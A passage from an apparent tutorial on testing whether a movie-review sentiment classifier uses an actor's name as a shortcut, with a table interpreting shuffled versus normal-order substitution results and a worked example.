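| Controls pass, similar effect in both orders | The classifier relies on the name in normal reviews, and shuffling preserves that reliance. |
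| Controls pass, larger effect in normal order | The classifier relies on the name, and shuffled reviews understate it. Position or a fixed phrase may matter. |
| Controls pass, effect only in shuffled order | The name matters as a fallback on scrambled text. It is not a shortcut for normal reviews. |
| Controls pass, labels change after shuffling, effect in normal order | The classifier relies on the name, and a shuffling test alone would probably have missed it. |

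The earlier example had an effect of 0.25 with the words in order and 0.10 with them shuffled. If those numbers are averages over many reviews, the example belongs in the sixth row.

The table applies equally to "dull". An experimenter who replaced it with a neutral adjective would probably find a large effect in normal reviews, but that wouldn't be a fault. To call Cage's name a shortcut, the experimenter also needs a reason to expect that its link with the label won't hold in other reviews. They could collect reviews of Cage's other films, or reviews from another site, and check whether his name still goes with complaints. If it doesn't, and the classifier makes more errors on those reviews when they contain "Cage" than when "Marlow" replaces it, the name is a shortcut.
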